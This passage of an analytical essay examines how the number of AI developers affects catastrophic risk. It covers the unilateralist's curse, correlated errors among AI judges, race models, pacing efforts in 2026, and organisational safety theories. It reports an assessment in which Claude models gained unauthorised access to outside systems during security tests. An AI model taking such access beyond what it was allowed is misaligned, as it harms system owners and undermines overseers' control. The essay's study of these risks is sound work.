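which comes to about 29 per cent for two people, 50 per cent for four, 58 per cent for five and 97 per cent for twenty. For an initiative twice as harmful, each person has only a 2 per cent chance of approving it. Five people would then go ahead 11 per cent of the time and a hundred people 90 per cent. This matters for any technology that becomes cheap, since the number of people able to use it can grow much faster than their judgement improves.

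A clear historical example is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many settlers in the mid-nineteenth century could have released them, and in 1859 a landowner called Thomas Austin did, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin's mistake also shows that a terrible project can look harmless beforehand.

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, because when any one person can block a project, one person's mistake can stop a good one. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. A hierarchy has the same weakness, because every level must approve a project. If each of five levels independently approves a good project 70 per cent of the time, all five will approve it only 17 per cent of the time.

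### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity to remedy the unilateralist's curse. Under this principle, someone who could act alone for the common good, or block others alone, should become less likely to do so, enough that the curse would disappear if everyone did the same. They describe several ways to achieve this, such as sharing information and trying to agree, though that fails if the information is itself the danger.

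People who cannot talk to each other can each require a higher estimate of an initiative's value before acting. If initiatives are as likely to be good as bad, with values in a bell curve around zero with standard deviation 1, four people do best if each acts only when their own estimate is above about 1, instead of above zero. For the harmful initiative with a value of −1, this cuts the chance that one of the four goes ahead from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. For a beneficial one with a value of +1, the chance falls from nearly 100 per cent to about 94 per cent, which seems a small loss.

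Members of a group can also hand over the decision while keeping their own opinions, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". A group could even let its tallest member decide, which would bring the chance of the harmful initiative back down to 16 per cent, the same as for one person deciding alone. A majority vote among five people would cut it to about 3 per cent. In 1974 American microbiologists did something similar when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar the following February produced guidelines.

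A vote raises the question of who may take part. If only those able to act can vote, enthusiasts will be overrepresented, because sceptics may never have bothered to acquire the ability. Bostrom and colleagues also mention a country that wants a vote on altering the climate but intends to go ahead whatever the result. They leave open who should be allowed to vote. Deferring to national law doesn't fully solve the problem, because the most permissive country then decides for everyone.

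An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) also suggested building institutions that make it rarer for one actor to be able to go ahead without the others' agreement. This is close to an argument for fewer independent developers, though an enforceable rule on who may release what would have the same effect without merging any companies.

The blog post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* qualifies the result. Someone who thinks carefully will realise that their own decision matters only if nobody else acts, and that in that case the others probably think it a bad idea. Suppose fifteen people each judge correctly 75 per cent of the time whether publishing a risky paper would be harmful. If the paper is harmful and they all follow their own impressions, someone will publish it 99 per cent of the time. If they reason as the post describes, each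 person with a favourable impression publishes only about 15 per cent of the time, and the chance that the harmful paper appears falls to about 43 per cent. Careful reasoning by individuals therefore helps, but much less than a majority vote, which would reduce the chance to about 2 per cent. The post cites research on government auctions in which firms allowed for the winner's curse impressively well, so some organisations may already reason this way.

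### Whether unilateral action has done more good than harm

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries would have voted against them. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, when most of his peers with the same access presumably thought it wrong.

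The post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on that concession. It adds the examples of Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who campaigned for hand-washing, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery. It also notes that the paper's 2013 version admitted the principle might have required Galileo to obey the Church, and that the 2016 version dropped the passage. It mainly argues that people who act alone already face plenty of obstacles, such as loyalty, punishment, lack of funds and the difficulty of having a better idea, and that a general rule in favour of conformity would add another. Where a technology is plainly dangerous, the post favours arguments about its specific harms.

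Bostrom and colleagues had already replied in part that people may remember the successful rebels and forget the failures. They added that even if the unilateralist's curse has done good overall, that may be only because past societies were too deferential, whereas scientists now win prizes for being original. The curse concerns people who want the same thing and disagree about how to get it. A commenter on the post argued that Galileo and Ellsberg are poor tests of it, because the Church and the officials who kept quiet about Vietnam did not share the rebels' idea of the common good.

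Another reply was that technology has changed, so a single release can now do permanent harm. A sceptic answered that every age has said this about itself. That is a fair warning, but an idea still differs from an organism that copies itself. Austin's rabbits were already breeding, so people could not spend centuries arguing about them as they could with Galileo's ideas.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but observes that institutions often deal with the problem already. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later testing exists to catch the side effects. Society also benefits from entrepreneurs who try ideas most people think worthless. The curse matters most where no later check exists, and Armstrong names three such areas: rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated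 fields and new technologies. He thought future AI belonged to all three.

On that view, the chance that a harmful project starts matters less than whether anyone can stop it afterwards. Once a laboratory publishes the recipe for a dangerous virus, objections come too late, so the decision to publish needs several people's consent. The laboratory can make most of its other decisions without that consent.

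### When the judges make the same mistake

All the percentages so far are based on the assumption that people's errors are independent. But two managers who attended the same university, read the same memo and work for the same boss may well make the same mistake.

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) measured how strongly errors are correlated among AI judges, which companies increasingly use to review code and check facts. They gave 28 language models 1,557 items to approve or reject, including computer programs and solutions to maths problems, and collected 174,384 votes. The correlation between the errors of open-weight models from different families averaged about 0.6, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. When the same model judged an item several times, the correlation was usually close to 1, so a majority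 of three such votes was barely better than a single vote. This supports the worry about copies of Claude reviewing each other's code in the Bun rewrite.

Li and Hai showed that shared errors weaken each arrangement's main strength. A hierarchy lets through more bad projects than p² implies, and a polyarchy rescues fewer good ones than p(2 − p) implies. When the errors overlap completely, both perform like one person. Adding judges also stops helping at some point. If judges are right 80 per cent of the time and their correlations are in the range that Li and Hai measured, a majority vote of even an unlimited number would still make between 21 and 90 per cent as many errors as one judge.

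Shared errors also weaken the curse. Suppose that everyone shares a single opinion in half of all cases and judges independently in the other half. With the earlier numbers, a two-level hierarchy would then approve a bad project 12 per cent of the time instead of 4 per cent. At least one of five lone individuals would go ahead 44 per cent of the time instead of 67 per cent. The hierarchy is still safer, but by a much smaller margin. Colleagues probably share more errors than strangers do, and some also hide bad news from their managers, so a real company's approval chain is likely to stop fewer bad projects than its number of levels would suggest.

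In Li and Hai's results, the best number of approvals to require depended on how much harm came from accepting something bad. Choosing the number on that basis, while also allowing for shared errors, cut losses by about 16 per cent compared with a simple majority. Four fifths of that improvement came from accounting for the harm alone. An organisation could apply this without statistics by asking for more signatures on the few decisions it cannot undo.

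### When the decider does not share the goal

Both models also assume good intentions. Sah and Stiglitz's screeners share the same profit goal, and Bostrom and colleagues' unilateralists want the common good. The case of He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, shows why this assumption matters.

In November 2018 the world learned that He Jiankui had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to alter human embryos, and that a woman had given birth to twin girls from them. He had recruited couples in which the man had HIV and tried to make their children resistant to the virus. Such changes can pass to later generations. Rules in many countries, including China, arguably forbade the experiment, but *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2018) reports that nothing stopped him.

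A chain of approval works only if the project actually goes through it. He Jiankui's gene-editing project had been approved on paper. Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (2019) describes an application to a Shenzhen hospital with the signatures of seven members of its ethics committee. The hospital later said that the committee had never met on the matter and that it suspected forgery. A Chinese court found that He had forged ethics documents. It also found that doctors had implanted the embryos without knowing they were edited, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case*.

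Many people outside the study knew more than the doctors did. A publicist who worked for the scientist later listed about sixty who had known or suspected what was happening before the news broke. Several objected strongly. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, wrote that the experiment put the child's health at risk. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor, spent more than half an hour telling the scientist why it was wrong and left assuming he had persuaded him. Yu Jun, a genome scientist who sat in on a meeting with the first couples, told Science, "If it's not my business, I pay very little attention."

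If sixty people each had even a 5 per cent chance of exposing the experiment, and decided independently, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one would do so. Yet a journalist broke the story, after finding the project in an online registry of clinical trials, and by then the twins were a month old. Some of the sixty had heard only after a pregnancy was under way, too late to prevent it. Others seem to have assumed that it was someone else's job to act. Having many people know about a project is therefore a poor substitute for having someone with the authority to refuse it.

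The scientist's motives are harder to judge. The court found that he had acted in pursuit of fame and wealth (Zhang, 2019, *Man sentenced for illegal medical practice*). But he said that he wanted to spare families the stigma of HIV, and he may have believed it. The court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. By then the experiments had produced three children.

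The principle of conformity would have required him to hold back in either case, and he plainly knew the arguments for restraint. In January 2017 he told a meeting in California that creating gene-edited humans before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". A few weeks later he applied for approval. That February, a committee of the American national academies said that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it admitted were vague. The day the story broke, he told a bioethicist who asked about those principles that he had complied with all of them. Vague criteria leave people to decide for themselves whether they have met them, the situation Bostrom and colleagues warned about.

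Countries can also act as independent deciders. Science reported that the scientist had considered basing a gene-editing business in Thailand, where he thought the rules might be less strict. John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor who discussed opening a clinic with him, had already created a baby with DNA from three people. Zhang carried out the procedure in Mexico because American rules did not allow it.

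## How the number of competing developers changes the danger

Extra developers can raise the danger even if each judges its own project correctly. Suppose every AGI project has a 5 per cent chance of ending in disaster, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster is then 23 per cent with five projects (1 − 0.95⁵) and 64 per cent with twenty. The risk would be this high even if all twenty developers agreed that a 5 per cent risk was worth taking, whereas the unilateralist's curse depends on disagreement about going ahead.

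A commenter on the essay by Davidson and his co-authors compared each additional project to drawing another ball from an urn that holds both aligned and misaligned AI systems. The commenter thought that good draws would not make up for bad ones because people are easier to kill than to protect, so an aligned AI that arrived three months before a misaligned one would help little. The commenter wanted one tightly controlled process that inspects each ball before drawing the next.

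### Shared flaws and shared solutions

The 64 per cent figure depends on the projects failing for unrelated reasons. Rival AI companies use similar training methods and hire each other's staff, so one undiscovered flaw could affect them all. If half of each project's 5 per cent risk comes from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, the chance that at least one fails is about 14 per cent for five projects and 42 per cent for twenty. If the shared flaw accounts for the whole risk, twenty projects are no more dangerous than one, because either all of them fail or none does.

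Projects can share solutions too. One of the essay's authors replied to the commenter that a single responsible laboratory might find a way to align AI and share it, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training methods are dangerous. Suppose each of five projects has an independent 40 per cent chance of solving alignment. If one solution protects everyone, the chance of success is 92 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for a lone project. If one failure destroys everyone, the chance of survival with five projects is 1 per cent. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a safe AI can contain an unsafe one. The author thought that good projects matter more at present, but that this could reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world. The commenter doubted that companies would give their rivals such a valuable secret.

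Merging projects also helps much less if the one that remains will probably fail. If each of five projects had a 90 per cent chance of disaster, cutting them to one would lower the total risk only from almost 100 per cent to 90. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2025), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, imagined a single project under tight international controls, with all other development banned, and wrote, "By far the likeliest outcome of this is that we all die." MIRI's *Summary* (2026) prefers an "off switch", meaning enough monitoring to halt development everywhere, to a national project in the style of the Manhattan Project. People who think alignment is fairly easy have little reason to accept MIRI's objection.

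Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk from AI depends on the choices of developers and governments, so it is not a fixed chance or a roll of "grim cosmic dice". If so, the number of developers also matters because competition affects those choices.

### Why rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner builds an AI, so extra teams don't add more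 AIs that could cause a disaster, and any added danger must come from the teams' incentives.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. It stops cutting precautions when the gain and the cost are equal, at

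s = μ/(en)

The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Adding teams raises this chance because each team is less likely to win, and so has less reason to fear that its own AI will fail. With e = 1 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for a fierce race and a mild one. In the fierce race, e is 1 and μ is 2. In the mild race, e is 0.5 and μ is 5, so the teams care less about who wins and differ much more in skill.

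| What the teams know | Fierce race, two teams | Fierce race, five teams | Mild race, two teams | Mild race, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams reduces the danger only in the mild race where each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams cut corners in that race and a weak team seldom wins against four others. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the most helpful way to change the number of teams is to encourage them to merge, and that splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

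*Racing to the Precipice* reports the surprising result that knowing more makes teams more dangerous, because a leader with full information takes risks when it sees a rival close behind. The later paper *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes an opposite effect. Rivals who learn that they are far apart may compete less, so information does the most harm in a close race.

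Developers who are behind may pose the greater danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development against an opponent. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. A game is weak evidence of how a company's board would behave, but this one suggests that the pressure Armstrong and colleagues described doesn't depend on players being perfectly rational.

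### Whether two rivals are the worst number

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that one team wins and the others stop. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumed that every developer ends up with a working product and that any one of those products could destroy everybody. He reached a very different conclusion about how the number of developers affects the danger.

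Each of N players chooses x, the amount of restraint to give up. For an AI developer, x might measure how much the AI may do without human approval. A catastrophe happens if any player's x passes a threshold that nobody knows, so the risk grows with the highest x that anyone chooses. If it happens, every player loses 1. If not, the players compete for a prize, and a player's chance of winning is its x^α divided by the sum of everyone's x^α. Here α measures how much a technical lead affects who wins. When α is close to 0, the players have nearly equal chances, and when it is very large, the player with the highest x nearly always wins.

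The prize is worth π to a player, on a scale where a catastrophe is a loss of 1. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, recalled thinking at first that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk a bomb that set fire to the oceans. Polborn treats this as π = 0, since no chance of victory would justify any added risk of the end of the world. Compton later agreed to continue if the odds of catastrophe were no worse than about three in a million.

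A player whose x is below the highest can raise it without adding any danger, because the highest x alone determines the risk. So everyone catches up with the least restrained player, and in any stable outcome all the players choose the same x. The player with the largest π has the strongest reason to go further, which means that the most reckless player sets the level for all of them. A level of x can be stable only if

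[(N − 1)/N²] · [π/(1 + π/N)] · α ≤ survival elasticity

where N is the number of players, π belongs to the most reckless one, and α is the decisiveness of a technical lead. The survival elasticity is the percentage by which the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls when x rises by 1 per cent. If that rise in x cuts the chance from 60 per cent to 58.8, which is 2 per cent lower, the elasticity is 2. The left side represents the temptation to loosen restraint a little more, and the right side the danger of doing so. When the temptation is greater, the most reckless player goes further and the rest follow.

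If α is large enough, no player holds back at all, even if they all value the prize very little. Polborn gives an example with π = 0.1, meaning the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. With α = 30 and risk proportional to x, his formula gives a 42 per cent chance of catastrophe for two players and 21 per cent for ten.

Ten players do better than two because a small increase in x is less likely to beat nine rivals than one, while a player's own death is just as bad however many others die too. Polborn concluded that two rivals are the worst case, but he proved this only for π no greater than 1, and the left side of the condition behaves differently when the prize is larger. The table sets α to 1 and gives in brackets the chance of catastrophe when risk rises in proportion to x.

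| Value of winning to the most reckless player | Two players | Three players | Ten players |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the loss (π = 1) | 0.17 (14%) | 0.17 (14%) | 0.08 (8%) |
| Ten times the loss (π = 10) | 0.42 (29%) | 0.51 (34%) | 0.45 (31%) |

When π is 10, the temptation is greatest with four players and stays above the two-player level until there are twelve, so two players are safer than any number from three to eleven.

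Polborn calls the limit on π mild, since a player with π = 1 would accept a coin toss between winning the prize and a catastrophe. That is reasonable if the catastrophe is human extinction, but doubtful for lesser disasters, because a company can lose no more than it owns, however many people it harms. A firm close to bankruptcy has little to lose, so its prize could easily be worth ten times its loss.

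He also holds the most reckless developer fixed while adding others, although a larger group is more likely to include someone very reckless. Suppose each developer has a 10 per cent chance of having π = 10 and otherwise has π = 1. The chance of at least one very reckless developer is 19 per cent in a group of two and 65 per cent in a group of ten. Averaged over these possibilities, the chance of catastrophe is 17 per cent with two developers and 23 per cent with ten. The larger group is no longer safer, even before counting the chance that one of the ten makes a mistake.

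### Newer models of the AI industry

Polborn's later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), reaches the opposite conclusion. It assumes that firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, whereas loosening restraint took no resources in the 2025 model. In this model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves more of it into speed and raises the risk. Above a certain number of competitors, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

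They suggest that where there are few firms, extra resources can make each one safer, so the best policy may be to limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, rather than simply deprive developers of chips.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the race between AI laboratories. The model covers the period from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that beats human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge accumulates during that period, so slower progress is usually safer. A laboratory that moves faster bears only part of the extra danger it creates, but it keeps all of its improved chance of commercial leadership.

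| Developers | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule on speed | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are useful for comparing the rows, not as forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that three racing laboratories put half their compute into making models more capable. Gan set the total danger so that extra laboratories working at the same pace would not increase it. The whole rise from 53 to 81 per cent therefore comes from laboratories racing harder. In another version, each laboratory adds its own fixed danger. Laboratories may then race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rose in every case Gan tried, with up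 to five laboratories.

Requiring more safety work left the chance of catastrophe high unless the laboratories also followed a common speed rule. When Gan raised every laboratory's share of compute for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the three rivals responded by racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 54 per cent. With the same safety work under a common speed rule, it was 4 per cent.

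Openness did much better in theory. In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its findings on capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, so they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. This is a serious argument for open research that critics of dispersed development tend to miss. But it depends on immediate, full publication, and real companies publish late and keep a good deal private. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the published findings too.

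Rivals who can watch each other may also hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of disaster that grows with the gap. If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader goes a certain distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, both patterns are stable, and which one occurs depends largely on what each firm expects of the other.

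Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pausing harder to sustain, because a firm that hides its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. *Racing to the Precipice* seems to contradict this by finding that information is dangerous, but the teams in its model choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other afterwards. Real developers respond to each other all the time, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide for AI.

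### Competing on safety, and using a lead

In the models so far, competition mostly leads developers to neglect safety. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Davidson et al., 2024) lists ways in which rivals might compete to be safer. They could look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. A single project would have no rival to outdo, and its teams might still race each other for resources or credit. The essay concludes that merging would reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps not by much, since regulation could reduce it too.

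Some evidence for a "race to the top" comes from Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, was founded partly to start one. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that when people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. This is Amodei's own account of his company's influence. Thezvi likes the method but objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to speed up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is little evidence on whether these work in the long run.

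Customers can reward safety only if they can tell which products are safe. The commenter with the urn argument guessed that fewer than 500 people could check a proof that one company's AI was aligned and another's was not. The author who replied pointed out that people often rely on a few experts, such as a regulator's staff, and that customers have a selfish reason to avoid a misaligned AI.

Forethought concludes that speeding up American development could reduce racing with China, since a longer lead leaves more room to pause later. Pooling American companies' compute might provide the extra speed, but it might also prompt China to pool its own, or make a pause politically harder if the purpose of pooling was to beat China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.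 If so, pooling that provoked China to race would do more harm than good.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The leading American company could therefore rarely pause for more than a few months before a domestic rival passed it. A merged American project would have only Chinese developers to worry about, and might be able to pause for half a year or more. But the extra bureaucracy could use up some of that lead, and Forethought thinks a single project might also innovate less. The essay's tentative conclusion is against merging, mainly because of the power that one project would hold.

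### Attempts to slow down in 2026

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. The race models predict that a firm will do this when its rivals have made no such promise, but a correct prediction does not establish why Anthropic did it.

In July, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. The letter, reproduced in full in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Companies did sometimes stop for their own reasons. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that a security breach had forced OpenAI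 to pause training. Anthropic also temporarily changed its pace, which Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called a good first step. But he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and he said no incident had prompted the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's rivals had not stopped, and Anthropic was still doing smaller-scale research.

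In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone reduces the danger more, though it has to hold back far more. If one of three laboratories cut its capabilities research almost to nothing, the other two would reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of compute. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 per cent, which is only 27 per cent of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that rivals should slow down when a firm convincingly commits to caution.

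A delay that outsiders cannot check is a poor test of that idea. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. It does cite one piece of supporting evidence, the company's October share prospectus, which had already told investors that Anthropic was delaying a new model by more than a month. A false statement there could have had legal consequences. The prospectus also warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors. The company had released new models as usual three weeks before the announcement, so the delay had cost it little in current sales.

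Developers that agree to slow down together risk being sued under competition law. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from jointly holding back their products, and to a customer a safety pause can look much the same. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

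Gan suggests separating agreements on the pace of research, or on safety standards, from agreements on prices and output. American guidance already allows for some of this. Under a test called the rule of reason, officials weigh the benefits of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting against the harm to competition. The test would not guarantee approval for a pact to slow research, and a merger of frontier companies would also face competition law.

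A pace set by law would avoid much of the difficulty, because the companies would be obeying a government rather than making a deal with each other. Amodei now wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help develop its successors, with an exception for safety work. He argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). He still opposes a complete halt, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

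## How large organisations catch or miss danger from within

Race models mostly assume that a developer makes its technology safer by devoting more time or computing power to safety. But extra time prevents an accident only if someone uses it to find the flaw and someone with authority acts on the finding. Large organisations can arrange for both, yet some of their worst accidents happened after an employee had reported the flaw.

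### What an organisation can have that one person cannot

Someone who works alone has to check their own work, usually with the same assumptions that led to any mistakes. An organisation can have the work checked by someone who answers to a different manager and loses nothing if the project is delayed. It can also employ people whose job is to raise objections. In 2025 OpenAI put all its safety governance under a committee called the Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

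These jobs do less good if the people in them keep changing. In July 2024, OpenAI reassigned the first head of its Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks. His successor stepped down the following year, and the company spread the team's work across several other teams.

Organisations can also keep records that let them find a problem nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 stored transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search missed some transcripts, which staff came across in August while preparing files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts included a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated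 first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no serious cases beyond those four. All four occurred in tests built by one outside partner, where a setup error had left the models connected to the internet.

A lone developer who had thrown away the logs could not have done any of this. But nobody read the evidence of the fourth case for about seven months, and staff found it because an outsider had asked for the files.

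Rehearsal is harder still for one person, who can practise only their own part. Nuclear plant operators practise emergencies as a team in full-size copies of their control rooms, where they learn who will call out which reading and who will act on it.

### Aircraft carriers and high-reliability theory

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that ran hazardous operations with very few serious accidents. These became known as high-reliability organisations. The researchers spent time with air traffic controllers, the electricity company that runs the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, and crews aboard US Navy aircraft carriers.

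Aircraft carriers look prone to disaster. Planes land on a short, moving deck, sometimes in the dark, close to other planes loaded with fuel and bombs. Many of the crew are about twenty years old, and so many leave each year that the ship is always training beginners.

In a 1987 article for the *Naval War College Review*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts explained how aircraft carrier crews operate safely. The ship has an ordinary naval hierarchy for routine business, but during flight operations whoever knows most about a problem makes the decision, whatever their rank. Several people check anything important. Before each landing, for example, the crew adjust the cables that stop the plane to suit its weight, and others on the same communications line listen for a wrong setting. Even the most junior sailor on deck can halt flight operations without asking anyone, and must do so if they see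 a danger. Sailors who raise a false alarm in good faith are not punished.

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who studied how people in such organisations think, retell how a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on deck. A loose tool can wreck a jet engine, so officers redirected all airborne planes to land bases until the crew found it. They then commended the seaman, whereas most workplaces would have taught him not to report such a mistake again.

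An aircraft carrier has a strict hierarchy, but anyone on deck can halt a landing. Giving every employee the power to cancel any product would paralyse a company. The veto works on a carrier because a mistaken halt causes a delay of about an hour, while a mistaken landing can kill people.

The Navy achieved this record by learning from failures as well as by planning. In 1967 a rocket fired by accident started a fire on the carrier *Forrestal* that killed 134 sailors, and the Navy used film of it to train firefighters for decades. Carrier crews also repeat the same operations thousands of times, which gives them plenty of small failures to learn from. An AI company that trains a different model every few months has much less repetition, and it may not get the chance to learn from a major accident as the Navy did.

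### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them. These systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can see, and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in.

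Perrow's main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 the pumps that fed water to its steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed after maintenance. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the control system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The instruments seemed to show too much water in the system, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor core melted.

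None of these failures was dramatic on its own, and the operators' actions made sense given what they could see. Perrow concluded that more rules and better training could make such accidents rarer but not rule them out. He also argued that an organisation cannot fully provide what these systems need, because the needs conflict: their complexity requires local staff who are free to improvise, while their tight coupling requires strict central control.

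He also distrusted backups. Suppose two safety devices each fail once in 1,000 uses. If their failures are unrelated, both fail together once in a million uses. But if one failure in twenty has a cause that disables both devices, such as a power cut, they fail together about once in 20,000 uses, and a third device with the same weakness would barely help. Backups can also cause accidents. In 1966 the Fermi reactor near Detroit partly melted after a piece of metal that the builders had added for safety broke loose and blocked the coolant.

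### The two theories and nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan set out how the two theories differ, then compared them using the American military's handling of nuclear weapons.

| Feature | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Leaders can put safety first | Safety always competes with other goals |
| Backups | They make the whole system more reliable than its parts | They add complexity, hide faults and encourage risk-taking |
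| Authority | Well-trained staff on the spot can take over in a crisis | The system needs local and central control at once |
| Learning | Organisations learn from accidents, near misses and rehearsals | Blame, secrecy and politics distort the lessons |

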